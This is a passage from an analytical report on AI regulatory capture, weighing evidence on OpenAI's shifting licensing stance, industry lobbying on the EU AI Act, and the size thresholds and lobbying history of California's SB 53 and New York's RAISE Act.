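Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied this hearing and five others that the subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024. Of the 21 people who testified, the great majority represented the technology industry. Leach argues that their accounts of what AI is and where it is heading made some kinds of regulation seem natural and others infeasible or even anti-American. The witness list shows who had the chance to persuade senators but not how far they succeeded.

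AI companies also disagreed about whether to create a new agency. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, testified against one and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies. Google, which had at least as much to gain as OpenAI from barriers to entry in frontier AI, told the Commerce Department in June 2023 that it preferred to strengthen existing regulators rather than create a "Department of AI".

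### Support from Microsoft and from researchers

Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, published a similar plan nine days after the hearing, in *Governing AI* (2023). The company thought existing law could handle most uses of AI, but it wanted a new agency for the most capable general-purpose models. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reported that these models and the data centres that train and run them would need licences.

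Licensing data centres would have affected a different market from licensing models. Microsoft was one of the world's largest sellers of computing power, and a licensing requirement could have made it harder for smaller data-centre companies to compete for AI customers. The requirement could also have served a safety purpose, since a regulator can find a large data centre more easily than it can find a model.

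*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, set out a more detailed scheme. It proposed processes for setting safety standards, a duty on companies to register and report on their models so that regulators could see what they were building, and some way to enforce the standards. Licensing was one option for enforcement, alongside voluntary certification and a regulator with the power to penalise violations. The authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Critics could fairly point out that the companies had helped to write the academic case for regulating them, though few people outside the companies knew enough in 2023 to write it without them.

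Senators Blumenthal and Hawley took up the idea in September 2023, despite Hawley's doubts about agencies. They published an outline for a law under which an independent body would license developers of the most advanced models. Congress did not pass the law.

### Who accused OpenAI of building a moat

Critics argued that OpenAI led the field but could not keep its methods secret for long. They said a licensing requirement would slow down later competitors, and fear of catastrophe would give politicians a respectable reason to impose one.

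The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this case in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which borrowed Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists". Andreessen's bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic were attempting regulatory capture. The same month Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's main AI research team, said that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. Ng also objected to using computing power as a threshold. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group founded by the industrialists Charles and David Koch, made a similar charge.

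These critics had interests too. Andreessen's firm invested in AI start-ups that a licensing requirement might have held back, although it had also bought shares in OpenAI. LeCun worked for Meta, which gave away the weights of its Llama models and stood to lose if regulators restricted open releases. Ng ran a fund that created AI start-ups. Americans for Prosperity had less commercial interest, but it opposes most new regulation of business. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of some accusations of capture, and cited Andreessen, his firm and LeCun among those whose accusations seemed to serve their own interests.

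An interested party can still be right, as Reynolds might have been about Philip Morris. But these critics inferred their conclusion from who would benefit, which Carpenter and Moss regard as insufficient. None of them produced anything like the internal papers that McDaniel and Malone found at Philip Morris.

Critics on the left, including the researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, argued instead that talk of hypothetical catastrophe distracted from harm AI companies were already doing, such as taking people's work as training data or exploiting low-paid workers. If they were right, the likely result would be capture by weakening, because Congress would prepare for future systems and leave current ones alone. Altman's remark to Hirono that licences were not for today's models gives this some support. But he also endorsed independent audits and labels for AI-generated images, which would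 have applied to current products. Near the end of the hearing, he observed that the senators had spent most of their time on current risks and said this was appropriate.

### The leaked Google memo

Supporters of the moat theory often cite *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*, a memo by a Google engineer that leaked in early May 2023, less than two weeks before Altman testified. The engineer argued that open-source developers were catching up quickly. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model had leaked earlier that year, and hobbyists were adapting it for around $100 to do things that Google struggled to do with millions of dollars.

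The memo shows that at least one well-informed person thought the leading companies were vulnerable, which makes a motive for seeking legal protection more plausible. But it was the opinion of one employee at a competitor, and it does not show what OpenAI's executives believed. The engineer also recommended that Google work with the open-source community, and did not suggest regulation as a defence.

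The licence Altman proposed also did not match the threat described in the memo. A licence above a high threshold would not have applied to hobbyists working with small models. It could have hurt them indirectly, by discouraging companies like Meta from releasing the larger models that hobbyists adapt, but this would have taken years to matter. Altman himself told the senators that few companies would be able to train frontier models "just because of the resources required". If he believed that, he would have expected a licence to add little to the protection OpenAI already had from the cost of training.

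### What policy experts feared in early 2024

Interviews by Wei and colleagues are the best evidence of how independent observers saw the companies' aims at the time. The 17 interviews took place in January and February 2024, about eight months after the hearing. The interviewees included one current and one former congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with people at European or British organisations. No interviewee worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI.

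Most of them feared that industry influence would leave AI rules too weak or prevent them altogether. They described companies seeking exemptions, pushing for self-regulation, or trying to move legal duties from the developers of models to the businesses that use them. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of the three doubted that this was happening. An executive at a think tank said that developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, so using regulation to keep out competitors was not yet a goal. An economist said that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

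The executive's reason became weaker as OpenAI grew. By May 2025, more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and the company had much more to protect. The economist's reason has held up better, though it covers only the cost of compliance, not the risk that a license is refused or delayed.

Other interviewees thought companies had mixed motives for supporting regulation. One believed that some companies sincerely prioritized public safety. The former congressional staffer suspected that large companies wanted the law to require what they already did, which would cost them little and force competitors to match them. This is close to raising rivals' costs.

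Wei and colleagues also asked how companies exerted influence. Interviewees most often named these channels:

| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and access to computing power | 10 |
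| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Relying on policymakers' deference to executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing news coverage, for example through sponsored content | 7 |

Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. The researchers warn that accusations of capture can be premature while a debate is still going on. They also found it hard to say what a captured policy would look like, because interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation. Only preventing harm came up in nearly all the interviews.

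Wei and colleagues chose interviewees for their expertise and availability, partly through personal referrals, so 15 out of 17 does not mean that 88% of all experts would agree. They also showed interviewees a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some of the answers. Because they left out company employees, their evidence about the companies' motives is second-hand. The interviews are good evidence that informed people worried more about weak rules than about rules that protect incumbents from competition, but much weaker evidence about what OpenAI wanted.

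### OpenAI's change of position by 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, opposed European-style regulation and had titled the hearing "Winning the AI Race". He asked how harmful it would be for the United States to create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process" for AI. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*).

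Cruz's wording encouraged that answer, and someone could support a narrow licence while opposing a heavy-handed one. But Altman did not draw that distinction or mention his earlier proposal. Microsoft had also changed its position.

| Issue | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval before release | Altman wanted an agency to license models above a threshold | Altman said that a heavy-handed approval process would be disastrous |
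| Safety standards | Altman wanted the law to require models to pass tests before release | Altman said that the industry should work out standards, which a government body could then adopt |
| Microsoft's view | It wanted licences for powerful models and their data centres | Its president, Brad Smith, said that approval requirements would "really slow innovation" |

Altman did not reject all regulation. He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on the level of risk, and told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough. He said he had become more cautious because he had "learned more about how the world works" and was more afraid of rules going too far. He complained that European procedures delayed OpenAI's new products there, sometimes by months.

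OpenAI had taken a similar position in its March 2025 submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan. The company proposed a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government that would shield developers from state AI laws. It also asked for restrictions on Chinese models that it considered a security risk. Those restrictions might be justified, but they would also have hindered some of OpenAI's fastest-improving competitors.

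### Which explanation fits the reversal

If OpenAI had wanted licensing mainly to keep out competitors, it should have wanted it more in 2025 than in 2023. It had more customers to lose, and Altman told Cruz that the American lead over China was probably not large. The reversal is therefore evidence against the simplest form of the accusation, but it does not refute it, because licensing had also become less useful as a barrier. American officials could not have stopped a Chinese company from training a model, and delays at home might have helped it catch up. A company seeking protection in 2025 might well have preferred restrictions on Chinese models, which OpenAI did request.

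Sincere concern about safety does not predict the reversal well either. In 2023 Altman said that licensing would become necessary as AI grew more powerful. Two years later AI was more powerful, but he no longer wanted prior approval. He may have changed his mind after dealing with European regulators. Marcus, who sat beside him in 2023 and had no reason to flatter him, said then that Altman's fears were plainly sincere. But someone can sincerely fear a danger and still oppose a particular remedy once it starts to look burdensome.

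Politics better explains the timing. In 2023 senators from both parties wanted to regulate AI and regretted having left social media alone. Asking for a licence made OpenAI look responsible and gave it a say in any law that followed. Philip Morris had hoped for similar benefits when it asked for a tobacco law it thought inevitable. By 2025 a new president had made removing barriers to AI a priority, and the senator running that year's AI hearing saw regulation as a threat. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". Microsoft shifted in the same direction, which also suggests that both companies were responding to the change in Washington.

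Later events also fit this explanation. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman confirmed that the US government had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model before its release. He said the process was voluntary but "we of course did it," and that working closely with government safety institutes would become more important as models improved. By then the government was taking a much more active interest in new models. However, an explanation based on political convenience can fit almost any change of position after the fact, so the fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Internal documents from 2023 would be much better evidence, but none have become public.

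The record helps in judging how far legislators can rely on a company's support. Altman's 2023 proposal might have survived as a detailed bill that OpenAI had publicly endorsed, but he never committed the company to a threshold, a standard or a date. OpenAI was also lobbying to soften the EU's AI Act while he was calling for regulation in Washington. Blumenthal had said at the first hearing that many industries favour rules in general and then oppose every actual rule, but he thought the AI companies would be different.

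## Industry pressure on the EU AI Act

OpenAI and other companies tried to soften the European Union's AI Act. Most of their requests would have reduced developers' duties, so the main danger was that regulatory capture would weaken the law. Leaked papers, official records and successive drafts of the law show much of what the companies wanted and how the text changed.

### What the Act requires

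The Act mostly regulates AI by its use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses in areas such as hiring and policing. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. During the negotiations, most people called these foundation models.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also document how the model works and inform businesses that build on it, though many open-weight models are exempt from this. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

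The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's individual calculations). A common rule of thumb is that training compute equals six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (small pieces of text). A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold. Doubling the parameters would raise this to 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. The developer would then have to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, but could argue that the model was not dangerous enough for the stricter rules.

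The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI models. The Council, which represents the member governments, and the European Parliament added it later (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). The final text is stricter than the 2021 proposal but more lenient than the version Parliament approved in June 2023, so whether lobbying "weakened" this part of the law depends on which version it is compared with.

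### OpenAI's requests in 2022

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told European Commission officials they were worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. That September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper with specific objections.

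| What OpenAI wanted | Parliament's text of June 2023 |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models should not count as high-risk by default | Put foundation models in a separate category with fewer duties, including risk assessments |
| Parliament should drop an amendment that made a system high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work | Left the amendment out |
| Minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions, should not count as high-risk | Exempted systems that had no material effect on human decisions |

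A policy adviser at European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for". Parliament's text was only its position for the final negotiations, but the adopted law kept the separate treatment of general-purpose models and a version of the exemption for minor uses.

The match between requests and results is good evidence of influence, but it does not show how much of that influence was OpenAI's. Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on businesses that use AI for high-risk purposes, rather than on the often larger companies that build the models. OpenAI said it had written the paper at the request of policymakers.

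Some of the requests were also reasonable. A chatbot's output nearly always looks like human writing, so the amendment could have classified a system as high-risk even for trivial uses such as drafting party invitations. OpenAI instead proposed labeling AI-generated content and telling users they were dealing with a machine, which addresses the deception more directly. Its wish to keep general-purpose models out of the high-risk category is easier to attribute to self-interest, since this would leave more of the work to its customers.

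### Mistral and the dispute over foundation models

The strongest opposition to rules for foundation models came from two European start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral started in April 2023 and had only 22 employees, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Just over two months after its founding, Mistral was discussing generative AI with the head of the Commission's digital department.

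Cédric O, a part-owner of Mistral and an adviser to the company, was France's digital minister until 2022. As minister, he said that "we need more regulation". In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives called the European Parliament's rules too heavy, and in October he warned that the Act could "kill" Mistral. He and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also sat on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that France's public ethics authority had barred O from lobbying former colleagues in government, and that French senators criticised the conflict of interest.

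France had changed its position too. In May 2022, when it chaired the Council, it proposed regulating foundation models regardless of how they were used. By November 2023 it was leading the opposition, along with Germany and Italy. Mistral's lobbying is one likely reason, but the success of ChatGPT had also made governments eager for AI companies of their own. Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French AI company, gave more direct evidence of industry influence. After attending a dinner with President Macron to which Mistral was also invited, he wrote that he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next.

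In Germany, Aleph Alpha met with ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. The company argued in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate applications rather than models, and the German government adopted this position. Robert Habeck, the economy minister, feared that very large companies could cope with the Act but smaller ones such as Aleph Alpha would struggle. The decline in new apps after Europe's data protection law gives that fear some support.

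On 9 November 2023, Parliament's negotiators reportedly walked out of a meeting two hours early because the three governments opposed any rules for foundation models (law firm Taylor Wessing, 2023). TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* describes the proposals that followed. The table compares them with the positions before the dispute and with the final law.

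| Proposal | Most foundation models | The most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | Binding duties | Binding duties |
| Commission's first compromise | Light rules | Stricter rules |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Codes of conduct, with no penalties at first | The same |
| Commission's second compromise, 19 November 2023 | Light rules | Light rules and a non-binding code |
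| Adopted Act | Binding duties on transparency and copyright | The same, plus binding duties to test models and reduce risks |

The three governments got the Commission to retreat, but Parliament restored binding duties for the most capable models in a 36-hour negotiation in December. Parliament gave up most of the other obligations it had wanted, including checks on fundamental rights. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable".

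Corporate Europe Observatory called the final version of the Act a major victory for the largest American companies. But it also reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the only model in the world above the Act's compute threshold for additional duties in March 2024. OpenAI, the market leader, had escaped Parliament's stricter version, but it faced heavier duties than its smaller competitors.

In February 2024, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies were already preparing the deal during the AI Act negotiations, when American companies appeared to lobby less and Mistral more. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to investigate whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft. The timing justified the question but is weak evidence of a secret arrangement, because large companies had good reason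 to stay quiet anyway while a popular European start-up made their argument.

Companies had more access to officials than their critics did. In 2023, 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI were with corporate interests, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. For members of Parliament, the figure was 66% for most of that year, up from 56% in 2019–22, according to Social Europe. But Parliament wanted stricter rules than the Commission or the Council did, so the share of meetings is a poor guide to how legislators will act.

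### The code of practice and technical standards

The Act describes the duties of developers of general-purpose AI models in broad terms. A code of practice fills in the details, and a company that signs it can show more easily that it complies. Independent experts led the drafting in 2024 and 2025, and about a thousand participants could comment. Model developers also had their own workshops with these experts.

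Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl had concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the process. The American government helped the companies. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission opposing the AI Code of Practice.

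The experts could hardly have written a useful code without asking developers how they test their models. Separate meetings with the companies are harder to justify, because critics don't hear the claims made there and so can't respond to them. Publishing the companies' submissions and the workshop minutes would have taken little effort and reduced this problem.

The main dispute over the text was about which risks developers had to examine. In March 2025, current and former EU lawmakers complained that the third draft presented tests of whether a model could enable widespread discrimination or spread disinformation as "entirely voluntary", when they were mandatory (Fortune, 2025).

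The final code of July 2025 required developers of the most capable models to assess four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For other dangers, including those to fundamental rights, developers had to follow a process to decide whether their model posed a systemic risk. This left companies much more discretion than the lawmakers wanted. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral signed the code, but Meta still found it too strict and refused, complaining of "legal uncertainties".

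The AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems come from technical standards written by two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Once the EU has endorsed a standard, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Writing standards takes years of committee work, which large companies can pay staff to do and most campaign groups cannot afford. The AI Accountability Lab cites a 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory as evidence that the industry has had too much influence over the standards. CEN and CENELEC also missed their 2025 deadline, which gave companies a new argument for delaying the law.

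### The delays of 2026

In July 2025, dozens of start-ups and large companies signed open letters asking the EU to pause the Act. According to BeBeez, the signatories included Mercedes-Benz, Siemens Energy, and the founders of Mistral and the German image-generation company Black Forest Labs. TechRepublic's *EU Considers Delaying Key AI Act Rules* reported that European industrial leaders wanted a two-year pause.

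In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. An early draft gave companies already using high-risk systems a one-year grace period, according to Fortune (2025). Parliament adopted a longer delay in June 2026.

| Part of the Act | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring | Postponed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 |
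| Rules for high-risk AI in products that have their own safety laws | Postponed to August 2028 |
| Duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2026 |

The Omnibus did not change the duties for high-risk uses, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). It simplified some obligations for smaller organisations and tightened the rules on AI-generated sexual images of children and non-consenting adults, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains.

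Industry got most of the delay it had requested for high-risk systems, but frontier developers got no extra time before the Commission could enforce the rules for their models. The delay mainly benefited businesses that sell or use AI for tasks like screening job applicants, and those applicants will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

A delay while companies wait for standards is easier to defend than a permanent exemption, because companies cannot follow unfinished technical instructions. If the standards were ready in 2027 and the EU postponed the rules again, that would look more like capture. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticised the Omnibus from the other direction, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real".

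### Counting capture in the news

The AI Accountability Lab's study is the broadest attempt to catalogue how AI companies influence regulation. It found 249 instances of corporate influence in 100 news articles. Abeba Birhane and six colleagues grouped the patterns they looked for into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate.

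Influence over knowledge and debate was the most common category, appearing in 55 articles. Evasion of the law came next. In 17 articles, the researchers judged that companies had disregarded existing laws, and in 14 that they had misinterpreted them. Among arguments against regulation, the researchers recorded "regulation stifles innovation" in 16 articles, complaints about red tape in 15 and appeals to competitiveness in 12.

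These figures depend heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that experts had shared in a private forum because the articles concerned regulation and capture, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from a systematic search. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. The Reuters figure is probably a better guide to routine coverage, but neither figure measures how often lobbying happens, since most of it never reaches the news.

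The patterns were also hard to identify consistently. Two researchers read each of the 100 articles separately and at first chose exactly the same patterns for only 21. For 35 articles, they had none in common. They resolved their differences through discussion and left out cases where they could not agree.

The study defines capture much more broadly than Carpenter and Moss do. Its definition includes breaking copyright or privacy law, although a company that ignores a rule has not changed it. The study also treats complaints about red tape as a way of justifying capture. These complaints are weak evidence because someone can sincerely believe that a law is too burdensome, as Raposo's criticism of the Act shows. The researchers say they did not measure the extent of capture, so their catalogue is most useful as a list of things to investigate.

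### Safety research as an argument against rules

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies can also use safety and privacy technology to resist oversight. Some techniques may help a company avoid an existing law. For example, a developer that trains a model on data that never leaves users' phones can argue that it never collected the data and that privacy law does not apply.

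Companies can also cite privacy-protecting techniques to influence a law before it passes. In 2021 Google told the EU that these techniques would make it impossible to meet some of the draft Act's dataset requirements. The final law has no explicit exemption for them, though its duty to summarise training data allows for trade secrets. Google also asked the EU to exclude open-source software, and the final law exempts such software from many requirements unless it has a high-risk or otherwise regulated use. That exemption helps Google, but it also helps volunteers and small companies, so it is a poor example of a rule that favours incumbents.

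Yew and Judge are mainly concerned with how companies describe safety tests. Developers present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety commitments, but describe the science of testing as too young for binding law. OpenAI and Anthropic have both called the field "nascent" when commenting on regulation.

The two claims can both be true, since a test might be reliable enough to warn a developer of a problem but too unreliable to justify a large fine. The argument is more suspicious when a company never says what evidence would make the science mature enough for legislation. The argument did not prevent binding rules in Europe, where the Act requires developers of the most capable models to carry out such tests. Yew and Judge also accept that the technologies may protect people even when companies use them to resist regulation.

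### Whether a small firm's exemption is capture

Mensch told TIME that regulating applications instead of models was the only way to prevent "US regulatory capture" in Europe. In this view, Mistral was a challenger defending itself against rules that only the American giants could afford to follow. Mistral was probably too small to be protecting a dominant position, but a small company can still weaken a rule at the public's expense. Governments may also find it easier to grant favours to a promising local start-up than to Google.

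An exemption for small developers can also serve the public if their models pose little danger, or if the added competition outweighs the lost protection. The compute threshold gives small developers much of this relief, since companies that train models below it avoid the most expensive duties.

The Commission's first compromise would have applied the stricter rules only to the most capable models, but Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, opposed regulating any foundation model, and France, Germany and Italy rejected the compromise. Their alternative would have spared OpenAI and Google from binding rules as well as Mistral. Mistral may have opposed the compromise because it hoped to build models large enough to face the stricter rules, which is a simpler explanation than a secret deal with Microsoft.

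The campaign for that alternative meets much of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The companies clearly intended to weaken the rules, they had remarkable access, and governments adopted their position. But the alternative did not become law, and people disagree about whether the provisions dropped from Parliament's text would have done more good than harm. If the final Act reflects capture, it is weak capture, because the EU still gained binding rules for powerful models, which its first proposal lacked.

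## Size thresholds in California's and New York's AI laws

California and New York have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and both laws exempt small developers from most duties. California's legislature passed its first attempt, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

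SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and the state could have sued developers whose failure to do so caused harm. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents.

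### Who supported the bills

If the largest developers wanted regulation as a moat, they should have supported these bills, while start-ups and their investors should have opposed them.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Lobbied against it | Welcomed the amended version |
| Google | Opposed | Left opposition to its trade groups | Took no prominent position |
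| Meta | Opposed | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step once it was law | Belonged to an alliance that called an early version unworkable |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it | Criticised an early version, welcomed the amended one |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| Start-up groups | Campaigned against it, led by the start-up investor Y Combinator | Were less active | Were less active |
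| Elon Musk, owner of the AI developer xAI | Supported | Took no prominent position | Took no prominent position |

The start-ups and investors mostly behaved as the theory predicts, but OpenAI, Google and Meta did not. They fought SB 1047 even though they had as much to gain as anyone from a barrier to entry. The bill may have harmed them more than a barrier would have helped, since it exposed them to lawsuits. It would also have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, and Google is one of the largest. But OpenAI and Meta still lobbied against SB 53, which dropped most of what these companies disliked.

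OpenAI later welcomed the RAISE Act, but this is weak evidence that it had changed its mind. California's law had already passed, and complying with a similar law in New York would cost little extra.

Anthropic fits the theory best, though not perfectly. In 2024 it persuaded California's legislators to soften SB 1047, partly by limiting the state's power to sue before harm occurred, and it still did not formally endorse the bill. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark warned that large fines in the draft RAISE Act could hurt smaller companies. A company that wanted to exclude small competitors would have had no reason to object to those fines on that ground.

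Many start-ups opposed SB 1047 although it would not have applied to them directly. Some built their products on Meta's open-weight models and feared that Meta would stop releasing these models if it could be liable for what other people did with them. Exempting small start-ups could not remove that risk. SB 53 creates much less of that risk because a developer can publish a model's weights as long as it also publishes the required reports.

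### How lobbying changed SB 53

Legislators weakened SB 53 before they passed it. In July 2025 the bill defined large developers as those with more than $100 million in annual revenue and required them to hire independent auditors from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded in September that amendments made "to address opposition concerns" had removed the audit requirement and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. The amendments also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

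Removing the audits helped every large developer. Raising the revenue limit helped only developers that earned between $100 million and $500 million, which is the opposite of what an incumbent trying to keep out smaller competitors would request. At least one change made the law stricter. The July version counted an event as catastrophic if it killed or seriously injured more than 100 people, and the final law lowered that number to 50.

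The removal of the audit requirement is the best evidence of capture in SB 53's history, specifically of capture that weakens a law. It does not show whether the public would have been better off with the audits. Few firms were qualified to audit an AI developer in 2025, though the July version of the bill allowed for this by not requiring audits until 2030.

### David Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

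On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Clark said he was afraid of where AI was heading. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming start-ups.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said that Anthropic sold its models to tens of thousands of start-ups and had no reason to hurt them. He added that the company would prefer a single national standard to separate state laws.

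Sacks was a venture capitalist working for an administration that wanted to override state AI laws. Amodei ran one of the companies that would benefit if the accusation were true but people rejected it. Amodei's main point is easy to check, however, because the exemption is in the text of the law. Sacks's claim about Anthropic's responsibility is harder to defend, because the company gave SB 1047 only lukewarm support and criticised the early RAISE Act, and legislators had their own reasons for writing the bills.

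Sacks offered no internal documents or other direct evidence of Anthropic's motives, so his accusation falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's test, as similar accusations against OpenAI did in 2023. Amodei's answer does not prove that Anthropic's motives were pure either, because a company can benefit from a reputation for responsibility, or from a law that makes its large competitors do what it already does.

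### Political spending

By early 2026 the AI industry had committed far more money to opposing state rules than to supporting them. The largest group, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules over separate state laws. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. When Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress, the group made him its first target. Meta put another $65 million into its own political committees, which concentrate on state elections.

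In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million in total, well under half of the $190 million that Leading the Future and Meta had between them.

The amounts indicate how much the donors cared about AI rules, but not why. If most large developers wanted strict rules to keep out competitors, their money should have gone mainly to candidates who supported such rules. The spending better fits capture by weakening, because a light national law that overrode stricter state laws would reduce every large developer's obligations. Some donors may sincerely believe that fifty sets of state rules would hold back a useful technology. Anthropic's donation deserves the same scrutiny, since it also gives a regulated company influence over the people who write the rules.

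### Which developers owe which duties

SB 53 classifies developers by compute and revenue. The enacted text, published in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of any companies that own it, that it owns, or that share its owner. A developer that has never crossed the compute threshold has no obligations under the law.

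| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
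| Publish summaries of risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part | No | Yes |
| Regularly send the state summaries of risks from using models inside the company | No | Yes |

The amended RAISE Act uses much the same limits, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*.

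A developer's revenue can be a poor measure of its resources. A company that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has little revenue could train a very powerful model and still face only the lighter duties. A small laboratory owned by a large company does not get the same exemption, because its parent's revenue counts.

### What an exemption does to an incumbent's gain

In the earlier invented example, a $40 million safety rule left the incumbent $160 million better off if the rule kept out a small entrant, but $40 million worse off if the rule exempted small firms. An exemption like the one in SB 53 therefore removes any gain from excluding small competitors.

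A size exemption does not remove the incumbent's gain from excluding a competitor just above the limit. Suppose the entrant already earns $510 million in revenue from other products and expects to make an extra $30 million in profit by entering the incumbent's market. It is too big for the exemption, so the rule keeps it out, and the incumbent is again $160 million better off. An incumbent could sincerely support an exemption for start-ups and still profit from a rule that burdens its nearest challengers.

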